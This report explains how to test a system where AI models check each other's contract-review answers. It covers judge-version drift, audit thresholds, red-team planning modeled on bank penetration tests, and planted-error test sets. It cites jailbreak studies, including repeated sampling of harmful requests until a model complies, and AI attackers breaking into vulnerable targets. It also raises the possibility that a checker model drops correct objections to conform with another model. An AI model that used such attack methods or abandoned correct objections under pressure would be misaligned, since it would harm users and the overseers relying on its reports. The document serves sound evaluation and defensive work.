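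Zhang and Yang tested whether the new versions differ from the old ones because they know more. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same short list of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions barely changed, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect as relevant ones. But the lists covered only about 5% of the defects that reviewers had confirmed, so better evidence might have helped more.

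Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score as *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*), where *z* is the judge's assessments of a proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, *w* is the weight of each criterion, *b* is a constant (not the base rate), and *g* is the step that turns the total into a score. A new version of the judge can change *w*, *b*, or *g*, and each change needs a different remedy.

| Failure | What changes | What the scores show | Remedy | Example |
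|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The constant *b* | All items move up or down together | Calibrate: convert old scores to the new scale | Qwen, mostly |
| Order | The weights *w* | Some items change places | Rescore the items with the new judge, or keep the old one | Gemma |
| Resolution | The step *g* | Different items get the same score | Withhold the new judge | Mistral |

Qwen's shift was mainly in the zero point of its scale. A correction fitted to 40 or more proposals from the pool typically left about a quarter or less of the average gap. But even a correction fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation between individual proposals, so the average was much easier to correct than individual scores.

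Gemma's average shift was small because large shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the third they had rated highest. Adding a constant to the scores cannot correct both shifts, and because some proposals changed places in the ranking, no conversion that preserves the old order can either. The change may have been an improvement, since the new Gemma matched the reviewers' soundness ratings better than any other judge in the study, but a company that kept its old threshold would still have seen different items pass.

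Mistral failed most completely. The new version gave 93% of the pool the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. Some of that turnover was existing noise, since the old version changed 38% of its own selection when it scored the pool twice. But the new ranking barely distinguished between proposals, and at least three quarters of its top 30% must have come from the tie.

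Mistral's written comments showed no sign of this. They were specific to each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked for a list of defects without a score, the new version separated clean anchors from flawed ones better than the old version had. Rewording the scoring instructions without changing their meaning partly restored the spread of scores. The same model also gave varied scores to code samples and still distinguished sound code from faulty code. In the contract system, such a failure might therefore do less harm if D read a checker's written objections instead of only comparing scores with a threshold.

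### Why the tests stay green

The Mistral case shows the limits of tests that check form. The program could read the replies to all 252 calls on the pool. Each reply contained a valid score and a reasonable length of text, so an automated test for either would have passed.

A test of content needs cases whose right answer nobody disputes, and those tend to be easy. Suppose the system flags any draft that B gives at least a 50% chance of containing an error. B gives 97% to a draft with a glaring error and 55% to one with a subtle error. After an update, it gives them 80% and 38%. The system now misses the subtle error, but the test suite still passes because it includes only the glaring one. Zhang and Yang saw something like this when they compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. The accept-or-reject decision changed on 12.5% of the anchors, half of which they had chosen as clearly clean or clearly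 flawed, and on 33% of 220 ordinary proposals.

Averages can hide drift as well. Suppose a test suite has 50 wrong notice periods and 50 wrong liability caps, and B catches 45 of each. After an update, it catches all 50 notice periods but only 40 liability caps. The total is still 90 out of 100, but clients who mainly ask about liability are worse off. Changes can also reach different users at different times. InfoQ notes that each of the three changes to Claude Code affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms.

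Finally, most test suites are small. Suppose a build passes if B catches at least 17 of 20 planted errors. If B's true detection rate is 95%, the chance of passing is 98%. If the rate drops to 85%, the chance is still 65%. Assuming that B's catches alone decide what the system stops, that drop would raise the number of faulty answers reaching the company's clients from 20 a month to 60.

If the test required 19 catches out of 20, the weakened checker would pass only 18% of the time, but the healthy one would fail 26% of the time, and engineers soon rerun or ignore a test that fails for no reason. Only adding more cases can reduce both false passes and false failures. The calculation also assumes that the 20 cases are a random sample of the errors B meets. If they are easier than average, as they usually are, the suite is even more likely to pass.

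### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose an inexpensive audit before a new judge goes live. The old and new judges both score a small set of anchors, including known good and bad items, which takes about 200 calls. The team then checks for the three failures, starting with the worst.

The team should not deploy the new judge if more than half of its scores fall on one value, or if it separates clean from flawed anchors by less than 0.30 standard deviations. If the judge passes, the team should next compare the two versions' rankings. If these agree less well with each other than each version agrees with itself on a second run, the team should rescore the items or keep the old judge. If the rankings pass this test but more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions have changed, the team can calibrate the scores on the anchors.

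The researchers settled these thresholds after they had seen much of their data, so two later pairs of judges provide a fairer test. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors, and DeepSeek's "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model by 0.42. Both new judges still separated good proposals from bad, and the audit recommended calibration for both pairs. For the GPT pair, calibrating on the anchors cut the share of changed decisions on the 220 ordinary proposals from 33% to 19%, which is useful but leaves much of the problem unfixed.

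However, these two tests applied only the thresholds for separation and for changed decisions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agreed with each other at 0.85 and with themselves at 0.89 and 0.92 (1 means identical rankings). Taken literally, the ranking test would have required rescoring, not calibration. The same is true of Qwen on the pool, though the paper treats that case mainly as a shift of origin. The audit seems more reliable at spotting a broken judge than at choosing between the two milder remedies.

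About 24 anchors were enough for judges that worked normally, provided the set deliberately included both clean and flawed items. When eight anchors were drawn at random, 62% of the sets could not support a comparison of the two groups. The contract company would need anchors from its own work, since Mistral's performance on code did not predict its collapse on research proposals. The company would obviously run the audit before a planned replacement, but it would detect a supplier's silent update only by scoring the anchors at regular intervals.

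## Planning the exercise: claims, testers, access and order of work

Regularly scoring an anchor set can show that a checker has changed, but not whether the system worked well in the first place. To test that, the company has to state what it expects to gain from having models check each other, in claims that a tester could show to be false. "The models check each other" is too weak a claim, because it is true of any system set up that way, even if the checker approves every draft.

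### Six claims and a test for each

The table turns the phrase into six claims about the contract system. The thresholds are examples, and a company with different clients might choose others.

| Claim | Test | Measure | Threshold | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system catches errors of each named kind | Submit drafts with planted errors, and sound versions of the same drafts | Detection rate for each kind; false-alarm rate | At least 90% for each kind; at most 5% false alarms | A lawyer reads every answer about that kind of clause |
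| B and C do not share their misses | Give both the same faulty drafts, separately | Share of B's misses that C catches | At least 60% | Replace B or C with a different model |
| C's correct objections survive until D rules | Show C faulty drafts together with B's approval | Share of correct objections that C keeps and D receives in full | At least 95% | C writes its objections before it sees B's review |
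| D decides rightly | Give D prepared files on which B and C disagree, with C right in half of them | Share of right rulings, separately for each half | At least 85% in each half | Every disagreement goes to a lawyer |
| B's estimates mean what they say | Lawyers read real drafts, chosen at random within each range of estimates | Gap between B's estimate and the share of faulty drafts | At most 10 percentage points in any range | Recalibrate B before using its estimates to release drafts |
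| The system beats its best single model at equal cost | Give the best checker the same drafts and the whole checking budget | Difference in detection rate at the same false-alarm rate | At least 3 percentage points | Use the single checker |

The 90% threshold comes from the harm that the company will accept. With 400 faulty drafts a month, it lets 40 wrong answers reach clients. If B and C each catch 80% of errors, 4% of errors get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 20% do when they miss exactly the same errors. The threshold for shared misses requires C to catch at least 60% of what B misses. This keeps the figure to at most 8%, which leaves a little room for D's mistakes within the 10% limit.

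C is in the minority when A has written a faulty draft and B has approved it. To test whether C still objects in that position, the testers run it on such drafts first without B's review and then with it. If C objects correctly without the review but drops the objection when it sees the review, it has probably conformed. Models' outputs also vary from run to run, so the testers need to repeat both versions.

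D's rulings need separate scores for drafts where C was right and drafts where C was wrong, because an arbiter that always sided with C would look perfect on the first group. B's estimates need to be tested on real drafts because planted errors make faulty drafts far more common than in ordinary work. B would fail based on the figures in the earlier reliability table.

The comparison with a single model is easy to leave out, and it may be the hardest to win. The fair rival is the best checker with the money for all three, which it could spend on reading each draft several times. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how strong plain repetition can be in a related field. An earlier study had compared 17 ways of tricking chat models into answering harmful requests, and the best had a reported success rate of 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues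 sent the untouched requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more varied, and at least one reply complied for 83% of them. (They used a different judge, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.)

### Why thresholds and stopping rules come first

A team that sees the results before choosing its pass rule can usually find a sensible-looking rule that the system passes. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight automatic evaluators judge the same replies from chat models under attack. For one model, Llama 3, the evaluators' estimates of the attack's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The highest figure came from a moderation tool that counted many refusals as harmful, mostly refusals to help with bombs or other weapons. Changing only the cut-off on another evaluator's five-point scale lowered its result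 from 4.6% to 1.3%.

The contract company has to make similar choices about what counts as a catch. Suppose B flags a draft with a wrong notice period but objects only to its tone. That might count for the first claim, because any flag holds the answer back, but it should not count for the claim about C's objections, because D needs the right reason. The company has to settle this in the plan, before anyone knows which choice would favor them.

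The plan also has to fix the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first had 392 tries at each request and, in effect, was counted as successful if any of them worked, while the second had one. An attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. Likewise, if the contract system randomly misses an error in 10% of runs, a tester who submits the same draft ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through. Allowing ten tries may be a fair test against a persistent cheat, but clients normally send a question once.

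The plan should set the number of test cases, because a team that can stop whenever the score looks good is more likely to pass a weak system. Suppose the system actually catches 85% of errors and the threshold is 90%. On 200 planted errors, it has about a 3% chance of passing by luck, but after the first 50 it has a 22% chance of scoring 90% or above. A team that checks the score then and stops if it meets the threshold will pass the weak system at least 22% of the time. The plan should also list any reasons for stopping early that are unrelated to the score, such as a test draft reaching a client.

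Some security testers reject pass marks. In the EU, large banks and other important financial firms have to let testers attack their live systems. According to the European Central Bank's guide to these tests, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the outcome is insight into strengths and weaknesses, not a pass or a fail. That makes sense for an open-ended search, since skilled attackers with enough time will usually find something. The contract company has a narrower decision to make, whether to send answers to clients without a lawyer reading them, and it needs a number for that. It can set thresholds for the six claims and none for the open-ended search.

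Plans sometimes have to change. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the legal rules for the banks' tests, lets testers depart from an approved plan if the firm's test leader and the officials overseeing the test agree. The testers' final report must then list the deviations.

### Who does what, and what each may know

The banks' tests also offer a well-developed division of labour. A small control team inside the firm manages the test. Outside specialists study likely attackers and propose scenarios, separate testers carry them out, and officials approve the plan. The firm's defenders learn about the test only when it is over because, according to the European Commission, staff who knew about it would be more alert than usual.

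The contract company could adapt this as follows.

| Role | Work | Knows | Does not know until the results are in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Writes the claims, thresholds and stopping rules | The whole plan | The running score |
| Case writers | Write faulty drafts and their sound counterparts | The contracts and the kinds of error to cover | The checkers' prompts, and which cases the system caught |
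| Operators | Submit drafts, keep the logs, and stop test answers from reaching clients | How the system works | Which drafts are faulty |
| Adjudicators | Decide whether a draft is faulty and whether an objection is right | The contract, the draft and the objections | Which model wrote each objection, and what the case writer intended |
| System owner | Agrees the scope and safety limits, and later makes the fixes | The claims and thresholds | The cases |

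People who know about a test in advance can affect its result. An owner who knew the cases could add a line about notice periods to B's prompt, and the lawyers who handle flagged drafts might read more carefully that week. Test drafts should therefore arrive by the usual route and look like any others, without file names such as "test_017". The operators keep a list of the test drafts' numbers, stored where the models cannot read it, so that the software can recognise these drafts and stop them from going to a client.

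Few companies will have five separate teams for this. One person can plan and run the exercise if a program submits the drafts. But case writers shouldn't adjudicate their own cases, because they already think they know the answer, and the system owner should neither write cases nor adjudicate them.

Adjudicators need to know the subject. In Wan and colleagues' study, one researcher labelled 1,040 replies using a written guide. The team noted that someone who can program can judge whether code would work, but may find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible. The contract company therefore needs lawyers who know the type of contract being reviewed.

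A company may want a model to do the adjudicating because lawyers are expensive, but the model's mistakes can make two systems that perform equally well appear different. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the model counts as successes, and *f* the share of failures that it counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the adjudicating model is right 80% of the time on each. It reports 60% for one system, where it more often mistakes failures for successes, and 46% for the other, where it more often misses successes. Its overall accuracy is the same for both systems, so the lawyers would have to check samples from each separately to find the problem. This matters most when the company compares its panel with a single model.

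### Independence and access

Builders tend to test for the errors they designed the system to catch, so other people should do the testing. It is less clear how far removed from the builders they need to be. Colleagues from another department are cheap and know the clients' contracts, but they may share the builders' assumptions and will probably share their managers. The European Commission accepts internal testers if the firm has a policy on conflicts of interest and the team has a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked at the firm for the past year. Every third test needs external testers, and a mixed team counts as internal.

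External testers can be hard to find. *Comparing the TIBER EU Framework with Other Established Non EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026), from the Maltese regulator MFSA, quotes complaints that the requirements for testers are too strict for the number available. In May 2026, the Bank of Italy found a shortage of skilled people in its own market. A company that checks contract answers has an easier task, because it needs good contract lawyers more than hackers. It could reasonably hire outside lawyers to write and adjudicate cases for the first exercise and after major changes, and use colleagues in between. In either case, the testers should report to someone other than the system owner.

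Testers' independence is separate from their access, since an outsider can have full access and a colleague can have none. Testers who know nothing about the design see the system much as a client does. Their results are most informative about ordinary errors, and they can't pick up the builders' view of what could go wrong. However, they are slow, and they can't test D properly because they can't control what it reads.

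Testers with partial knowledge might know that one model reviews and another objects, but not see the prompts. This lets them target the interactions between models, for example with a draft whose error is apparent only when two clauses are compared.

Testers with full knowledge can read every prompt and log and can feed D a prepared disagreement. Testing two of the six claims, those about C's objections and D's rulings, requires this access. But a tester who has read B's prompt will write errors that fall just outside what it covers. The resulting detection rate measures how well the system copes with someone who knows its weaknesses, and it will probably be lower than the rate for A's unintentional mistakes. The company should report the two rates separately.

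The US standards agency NIST, in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), recommends testing from outside before testing from inside when the same people do both, because they can't forget what they learn inside. In the banks' tests, the control team can give testers who get stuck a piece of information or access so that they can go on to the next stage. The regulation calls this a "leg-up", and it is recorded in the report. If outside testers spent a week failing to get anything past B, the planner could let them read B's prompt or give them a draft that B had already passed, so that they still had time to test D.

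NIST says that tests run without telling staff are slower, more expensive and riskier than announced ones, and tend to find only the most basic weaknesses, although they give a better picture of everyday security. For the contract company, secrecy is worthwhile only where it is also testing how people behave.

### The order of work

The team first runs a pilot of perhaps 40 drafts to find out whether the adjudicators agree on what counts as a material error, what a run costs, and whether the logs are complete. Wan and colleagues sensibly wrote their labelling guide after a pilot and finalised it before the real labelling began. The team can still change its definitions and thresholds at this stage, but it should then leave the pilot drafts out of the results.

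The operators then test the components separately. They give B and C faulty drafts one at a time, and give D its prepared disagreements. By now the engineers should have dealt with timeouts and lost messages, so a failure is more likely to reflect a model's judgement than a fault in the connections between models. If D ignores sound objections in these tests, the team will know to check D when the whole system lets errors through.

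The testers then run new drafts through the whole system, because models can behave differently when they work together. In the contract system, C might object well when it reads only the draft, but badly when it also reads B's long, confident review. The ECB makes the same distinction for banks, where conventional penetration tests often examine one system in isolation and cannot show how an attack on the entire firm would go.

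After that, different testers, who have not seen the component test results, search freely for failures within the agreed limits for a week or two. Using different people keeps the search consistent with NIST's advice, since the component tests reveal a good deal about the system's inner workings. The testers' successes show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. If one of them discovers that the system never notices a reference to a schedule that doesn't exist, the report should include that as a finding but leave it out of the detection rate, because the tester went looking for it. In the next exercise, missing schedules can become a named kind of error with its own threshold.

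The next step is to fix the weaknesses found. In the banks' tests, attackers and defenders replay the attack together, and the firm then writes a plan that lists each weakness's root cause, its remedy, who is responsible for it and the risk of doing nothing. Builders and testers of the contract system could review the missed drafts in the same way, reading what B, C and D wrote about each one. A missed notice period might come from a poor prompt or from a contract so long that B never received the relevant page, and each cause needs a different remedy.

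The last step is a retest on fresh cases, because once the builders have seen the old ones, a better score may mean only that B's prompt now mentions them. The simplest precaution is for the case writers to prepare extra drafts at the start, which the planner keeps from the builders until the fixes are in place. The retest should also include sound drafts, to show whether the fixes have raised the false-alarm rate.

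### What to log

For every draft, the log should record the exact text each model received and returned, the version of each model and prompt, the settings, the cost, and any failed or repeated call. It should also record D's ruling, the adjudicators' decisions, and any access the testers gained. If the company kept only the final rulings, nobody could later find out whether C had objected to a draft that went out with an error.

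Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the data that earlier researchers had logged was not detailed enough to reanalyse. They warn that without very fine-grained records, faults in a comparison often can't be fixed afterwards. The log should also cover failed attempts. The European Commission requires bank testers to report the routes that failed as well as those that worked, and a detection rate can't be calculated without the errors that the system caught. Sinha and colleagues recommend building the logging into the testing tools, which is more reliable than asking busy testers to take notes.

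### How much depends on the red team

A detection rate depends on both the system and the red team testing it. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, tested four chatbots for abusive replies about women, using 1,000 provocative questions from each of seven language models. The combined results made Llama3-8B look clearly the worst of the four. But a tester who had used only the questions from Mistral-7B, a reasonable choice, would have concluded that Llama3-8B was the fairest. The experiment used models that are small by current standards and covered one kind of harm, so it doesn't show how often rankings flip, but it does show that relying on one attacker can reverse a conclusion.

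Attackers also differ in how often they succeed and how many routes they try. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), AI models made 400 attempts to break into the same deliberately vulnerable target. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded fully in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. But GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs, while Flash-Lite never reused the passwords it had found, so it might miss any weakness that depends on them. The study recommends at least 30 runs for each pairing of attacker and target. More runs would make the success rates more precise, but they wouldn't test the routes Flash-Lite never takes.

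The automated attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026) substantially outperformed human red-teamers, so a system that had held up against people might do much worse against a similar model. Strength isn't the contract company's only consideration in choosing an attacker, though, because a very capable one might write errors far subtler than anything A produces.

Zollo and colleagues advise using several red-teaming methods side by side. The company could have two teams, such as a group of lawyers and a language model, write cases independently, and report a detection rate for each. A large gap between the rates would be worth reporting too. The company should also keep at least one team's methods the same in the retest, because if a weaker team writes the second set of errors, the detection rate will rise even if the fixes did nothing.

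### Models, systems and organisations

Two critiques from 2025 argue that AI red-teaming has become too narrow. In one of them, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) say that it concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects the systems, users and organisations around them. They want red teams involved from the start of a project, when it is still possible to ask whether AI is the right solution, until the system is retired. They also want mixed teams, and they say red-teaming is merely for show without a process for tracking findings, fixing them and checking that the fixes cause no new problems.

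Sinha and colleagues reach a similar view from a review of 99 papers on red-teaming AI and 69 on red-teaming ordinary computer systems. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the testers and the owner agree on scope and rules, and none of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what working teams do, and many AI papers study a single model on purpose, but it is still striking that none of the AI papers reported this planning.

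Both works argue a position without testing whether broader exercises find more serious problems. Majumdar and colleagues concede that methods from computer security may not fully carry over to AI. A broad exercise also costs more and can become so general that it measures nothing. But the critics' main point is hard to dispute for systems in which models check one another, because the product is the interaction between the models.

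The six claims have this kind of gap. They count a draft as caught once D rejects it or hands it to a person, but none of them covers what the person does next. If the lawyers approve 10% of the 360 faulty drafts that the system flags each month, another 36 wrong answers go out, and the total rises from 40 to 76. No change to B, C or D would fix that. The lawyers might approve faulty drafts because they face a queue of 840 flags, or because a manager praises quick replies. The operators can measure how often this happens by putting known faulty drafts into the lawyers' queue during an ordinary week and counting how many are approved. The company should tell the lawyers beforehand that such checks happen from time to time, but not when.

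## Building the test cases: planted errors and clean controls

For most of the six claims, testers need drafts whose faults they already know. Planting errors is much faster than looking for natural ones. At a base rate of 4%, the company's lawyers would have to read about 5,000 drafts to find 200 natural errors, which would take 833 hours at ten minutes a draft. To plant an error, a lawyer takes a sound draft, puts one mistake into a copy, and keeps an unaltered copy as the clean control.

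### Making the pairs

The test cases should be built from a random sample of A's recent drafts, with clients' names removed. Real drafts have the length, style and mix of contracts that the checkers normally review, which a lawyer writing drafts from scratch would struggle to reproduce.

The case writers then list the kinds of error to plant. They can find the mistakes A tends to make in past complaints and lawyers' corrections, and can add rare mistakes that would do serious harm. Each kind of error needs easy and hard versions. Two lawyers may well disagree about how subtle an error is, so it helps to define difficulty by something they can check, such as where in the contract the evidence lies.

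| Kind of error | Easy: the evidence is in the cited clause | Hard: the evidence is elsewhere in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 30 days' notice instead of the 90 in the clause | 90 days' notice, as in the clause, although an amendment cut it to 60 |
| Missing exception | No mention of an exception in the same clause | No mention of an exception in a schedule |
| Wrong party | Repairs assigned to the landlord instead of the tenant | A duty assigned to the wrong company because the draft ignores the definitions |
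| Wrong source | A clause on insurance cited for a statement about rent | A clause cited although a side letter cancelled it |

With 25 pairs for each of the eight combinations, the set has 200 planted errors and 200 controls.

Omissions are easy to forget because there is no wrong sentence to point at. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a test with 416 faults planted in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check, so it can have missed at most one of the other 378. The same omission also occurred in unmodified runs. Among 587 that the grader had accepted, a rule-based checker found nine in which the agent had rightly placed no order but had not retrieved the laboratory result that justified the decision.

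B should catch easy errors more often than hard ones. *Noise-Response Calibration* corrupted judges' inputs by increasing amounts and tested whether performance fell. Performance fell predictably on text but did not fall significantly on most tabular datasets. If B caught hard errors as often as easy ones, the lawyers might have graded the difficulty badly, or B might be reacting to something other than the contract.

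Each faulty copy should contain one error. If a draft had five and B flagged it, the flag wouldn't show which one B had noticed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) put five errors into each of 30 documents, so it needed a points system, based on line numbers and shared words, to match each complaint to an error.

Matched controls are worth making, even though the company has thousands of other sound drafts, because they rule out irrelevant differences between the flawed drafts and the controls. Suppose B tends to flag answers about long contracts, and the case writers happened to plant most of their errors in those answers. Unrelated controls about shorter contracts would make B look good at finding errors. In a matched pair, the contract's length is the same, so it can't explain a difference in the verdicts.

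Signs of editing can reveal which copy contains the planted error. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in its test pairs for programs that grade AI assistants. In one kind of pair, the faulty copy gains a claim that the assistant did something it never did, and the control gains a claim that the record supports. Both copies have an added sentence, so the addition alone doesn't show which one is faulty. Similarly, a lawyer who changes a notice period in one copy could reword a sentence in the other without changing its meaning.

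Sanayei and colleagues also excluded cases in which a duplicate could confuse the result. If an assistant had made the same successful request twice, deleting one would not create a fault. Similarly, if a contract draft gives the notice period in two places, the case writer should change both, because changing only one creates a contradiction that B could spot without opening the contract.

Some controls should look suspicious but contain no errors. In *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026), the 15 control batches included sound data whose statistics resembled those of the faulty batches. For contracts, a correct answer about an unusually short notice period would be a similar control, since a checker that simply flags unusual numbers would wrongly flag it.

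### Confirming the labels and hiding the set

Two lawyers who did not write the cases should then read every copy against the contract, without knowing which one contains the planted error. This is the most expensive step, but a few bad labels can ruin a result. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 models to review pairs of correct and buggy chip designs, written in code and labeled by a simulator. In six of the 120 pairs, the supposedly buggy design was logically fine and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of all apparent misses, and excluding them lowers the models' miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%.

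Clean labels can be wrong too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise other models' answers and ran it on answers that a first human rater had called flawless. Where the critic identified a problem, people who reviewed the answer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered its rating. In a separate exercise without the critic, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. If a checker finds an unnoticed error in a control, the finding is wrongly counted as a false alarm. *When Does a Second Model Help?* has this weakness because its researchers did not independently check the original documents for defects.

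The lawyers should recheck the labels that the checkers dispute and a random sample of the undisputed cases. Rechecking only the disputed labels saves money but favours the checkers, because it removes wrong labels that counted against them and leaves those that counted for them.

Hiding the finished set from the builders and the models also means never pasting it into a service that might use it for training. The builders can have a separate practice set. The two copies of a pair should go through the system in separate runs, because B never has a clean copy to compare with in ordinary work. When Mahmud showed models both designs side by side, most picked the correct one more reliably than they had judged the two separately.

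### Scoring against the controls

A checker that flags every draft has a detection rate of 100%, and one that flags 90% of drafts at random would, on average, meet the company's 90% threshold without reading any of them. Real models can come close to flagging indiscriminately. In Mahmud's tests, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the buggy designs, compared with 3.5% for Claude Haiku 5.5, but it also rejected 59% of the correct designs, compared with 1.8% for Haiku.

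A simple remedy is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. The contract system scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, and a checker that flags drafts at random scores zero on average, no matter how many it flags. But this score gives the two rates equal weight, and they may not be equally important. A system with 95% detection and 10% false alarms would also score 0.85, yet each month it would catch 20 more errors than the contract system and raise 480 more false alarms.

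Sanayei and colleagues used this difference to compare five programs that grade the work of AI personal assistants. Their own program, SAURON, looks for evidence in the trace (the log of the assistant's actions) and in the data and files the assistant left behind. It checks each claim against the source before relying on it. The test suite has 637 pairs, 49 in each of 13 families of fault. In one family, the researchers removed a successful action from the trace. In another, they changed a stored value so that it no longer matched the assistant's report. Each copy comes with one requirement, which the grader marks as met or unmet. A grader's score for each family is the share of faulty copies it judges correctly minus the share of controls it judges wrongly, and its overall score is the average across the 13 families.

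All the graders in this test ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Grader | Evidence beyond the final reply | Detection | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Stored data and trace | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
| Autorubric, with the trace added | Trace | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Gandalf, with the trace added | Stored data and trace | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Stored data and trace | 78% | 42% | 0.36 |
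| Gandalf | Stored data | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| Archipelago | Changes to stored data | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Autorubric | None | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

Many of the faults are visible only in the trace, so graders that normally work without it had little chance of catching them. The comparison is fairer in the rows with the trace added, where SAURON still leads by 0.24.

The baseline for this suite is slightly above zero, because a grader that marked every requirement as met would score 0.08 overall. Archipelago did no better than this. Such a grader would score 1 in one family, where an outside service fails but the requirement is only that the assistant tried, so "met" is the right verdict for both copies. It would score zero in the other twelve families.

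The results behind the averages are also very uneven. With the trace added, Autorubric scored 1.00 on actions in the wrong order, while SAURON scored 0.69. But when a stored value no longer matched the assistant's report, Autorubric, which had no access to the stored data, scored −0.94. That score means it flagged at least 94% of the sound copies and at most 6% of the faulty ones.

SAURON's lead is large, but its designers also wrote the test. They fixed its instructions before running the suite, which makes the result more credible. Every case came from the same assistant doing the same type of work, and the 49 pairs in each family share a template, so the 637 pairs are less varied than a reader might expect from a set that size.

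A stricter method counts a catch only if the checker flags the faulty copy and passes its twin. *EngTrace* (2025) applies it to 120 worked engineering answers. Half had a one-digit slip in an intermediate value, and half had a conceptual defect, such as a misstated rule, with every digit unchanged. The four judges marked at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors. (A checker that flagged half of all copies at random would score 25% by this method, so it doesn't remove the need to report false alarms.)

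A model can also be right to flag a design but give the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs in Mahmud's study, but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

### Edits that should not change the verdict

A checker should change its verdict when an error is planted, but not when the text is paraphrased or given a few extra blank lines. The Judge Reliability Harness, free software from the research institution RAND, tests for both. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a label flip test, in which a model rewrites an answer so that the correct verdict is reversed. Other tests change only the layout, wording or length. Another uses exact duplicates to show how much a judge varies when nothing has changed.

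The team tried the harness on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, all of them well behind the best models of late 2026. The four benchmarks were FORTRESS and HarmBench, which cover misuse and harmful content, PERSUADE, which consists of student essays marked from 1 to 6, and AgentHarm, which consists of harmful tasks with many steps. The team took 16 items from AgentHarm and, by its account, ten from each of the others. (HarmBench scores such as 53.3% are impossible with ten items and would fit 15.)

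No judge was consistently reliable. On FORTRESS, the judges gave the reversed verdict for only 50% of flipped answers on average, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. On HarmBench, they averaged 63%.

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout affect the judges more than changes in wording do. On PERSUADE, average scores were 35% to 52.5% for three layout changes and 60% for paraphrases. But the judges averaged only 37.5% on exact duplicates, so ordinary inconsistency may account for much of the apparent sensitivity to layout. The contract company should run the untouched drafts several times before attributing a changed verdict to bullet points.

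In the AgentHarm test, two of the four judges showed opposite weaknesses. The harness edited 16 transcripts to break the rules and 16 to comply with them. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet for this test, missed five of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged one compliant transcript. Gemini missed two violations but wrongly flagged four compliant transcripts. The other two judges each missed two violations and wrongly flagged one compliant transcript. A gap of three transcripts out of 16 could easily be chance, so these results are more useful for showing what to measure than for ranking the judges.

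People had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts meant to break the rules, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered. They accepted all the rewrites for FORTRESS and HarmBench without changes, although a smaller model had made those. Some of the "flipped" answers in those two sets may not have flipped, which would make the judges look worse than they were.

### Contradictions and false reports

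A perfect score on planted errors may only show that the errors were easy to see. In *Agentic Deep Elastic Strain Engineering of Semiconductor Electronic Properties*, Shi (2026) had one AI agent design strained forms of silicon and diamond and a second agent verify the designs. Shi then planted seven kinds of fault in copies of the verifier's input, three copies per kind. The verifier rejected all 18 copies with the first six kinds, such as a result that missed the target or a rough calculation labelled as an accurate one. It also approved three clean controls, but three are too few to say much about false alarms, because a verifier that rejected half of all sound designs would still approve all three one time in eight.

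The seventh fault was a strain given in percent where the system expected a fraction, and the verifier missed it in all three copies that contained it. The full system can still catch some faults that one component misses. In this case, the software rejects any value above 0.25, so it would have blocked most such inputs.

Shi describes the planted faults as explicit contradictions in the evidence, and the verifier had no tools during this test. In live use, it rejected five of 13 designs, all because a more accurate calculation, which required its tools, disagreed with the estimate used in the search. The planted faults therefore tested how well the verifier read its input but not how well it recalculated, which was its most useful work. Similarly, if the contract company tested B on drafts with the relevant clause pasted in, it would learn little about whether B finds the right clause itself.

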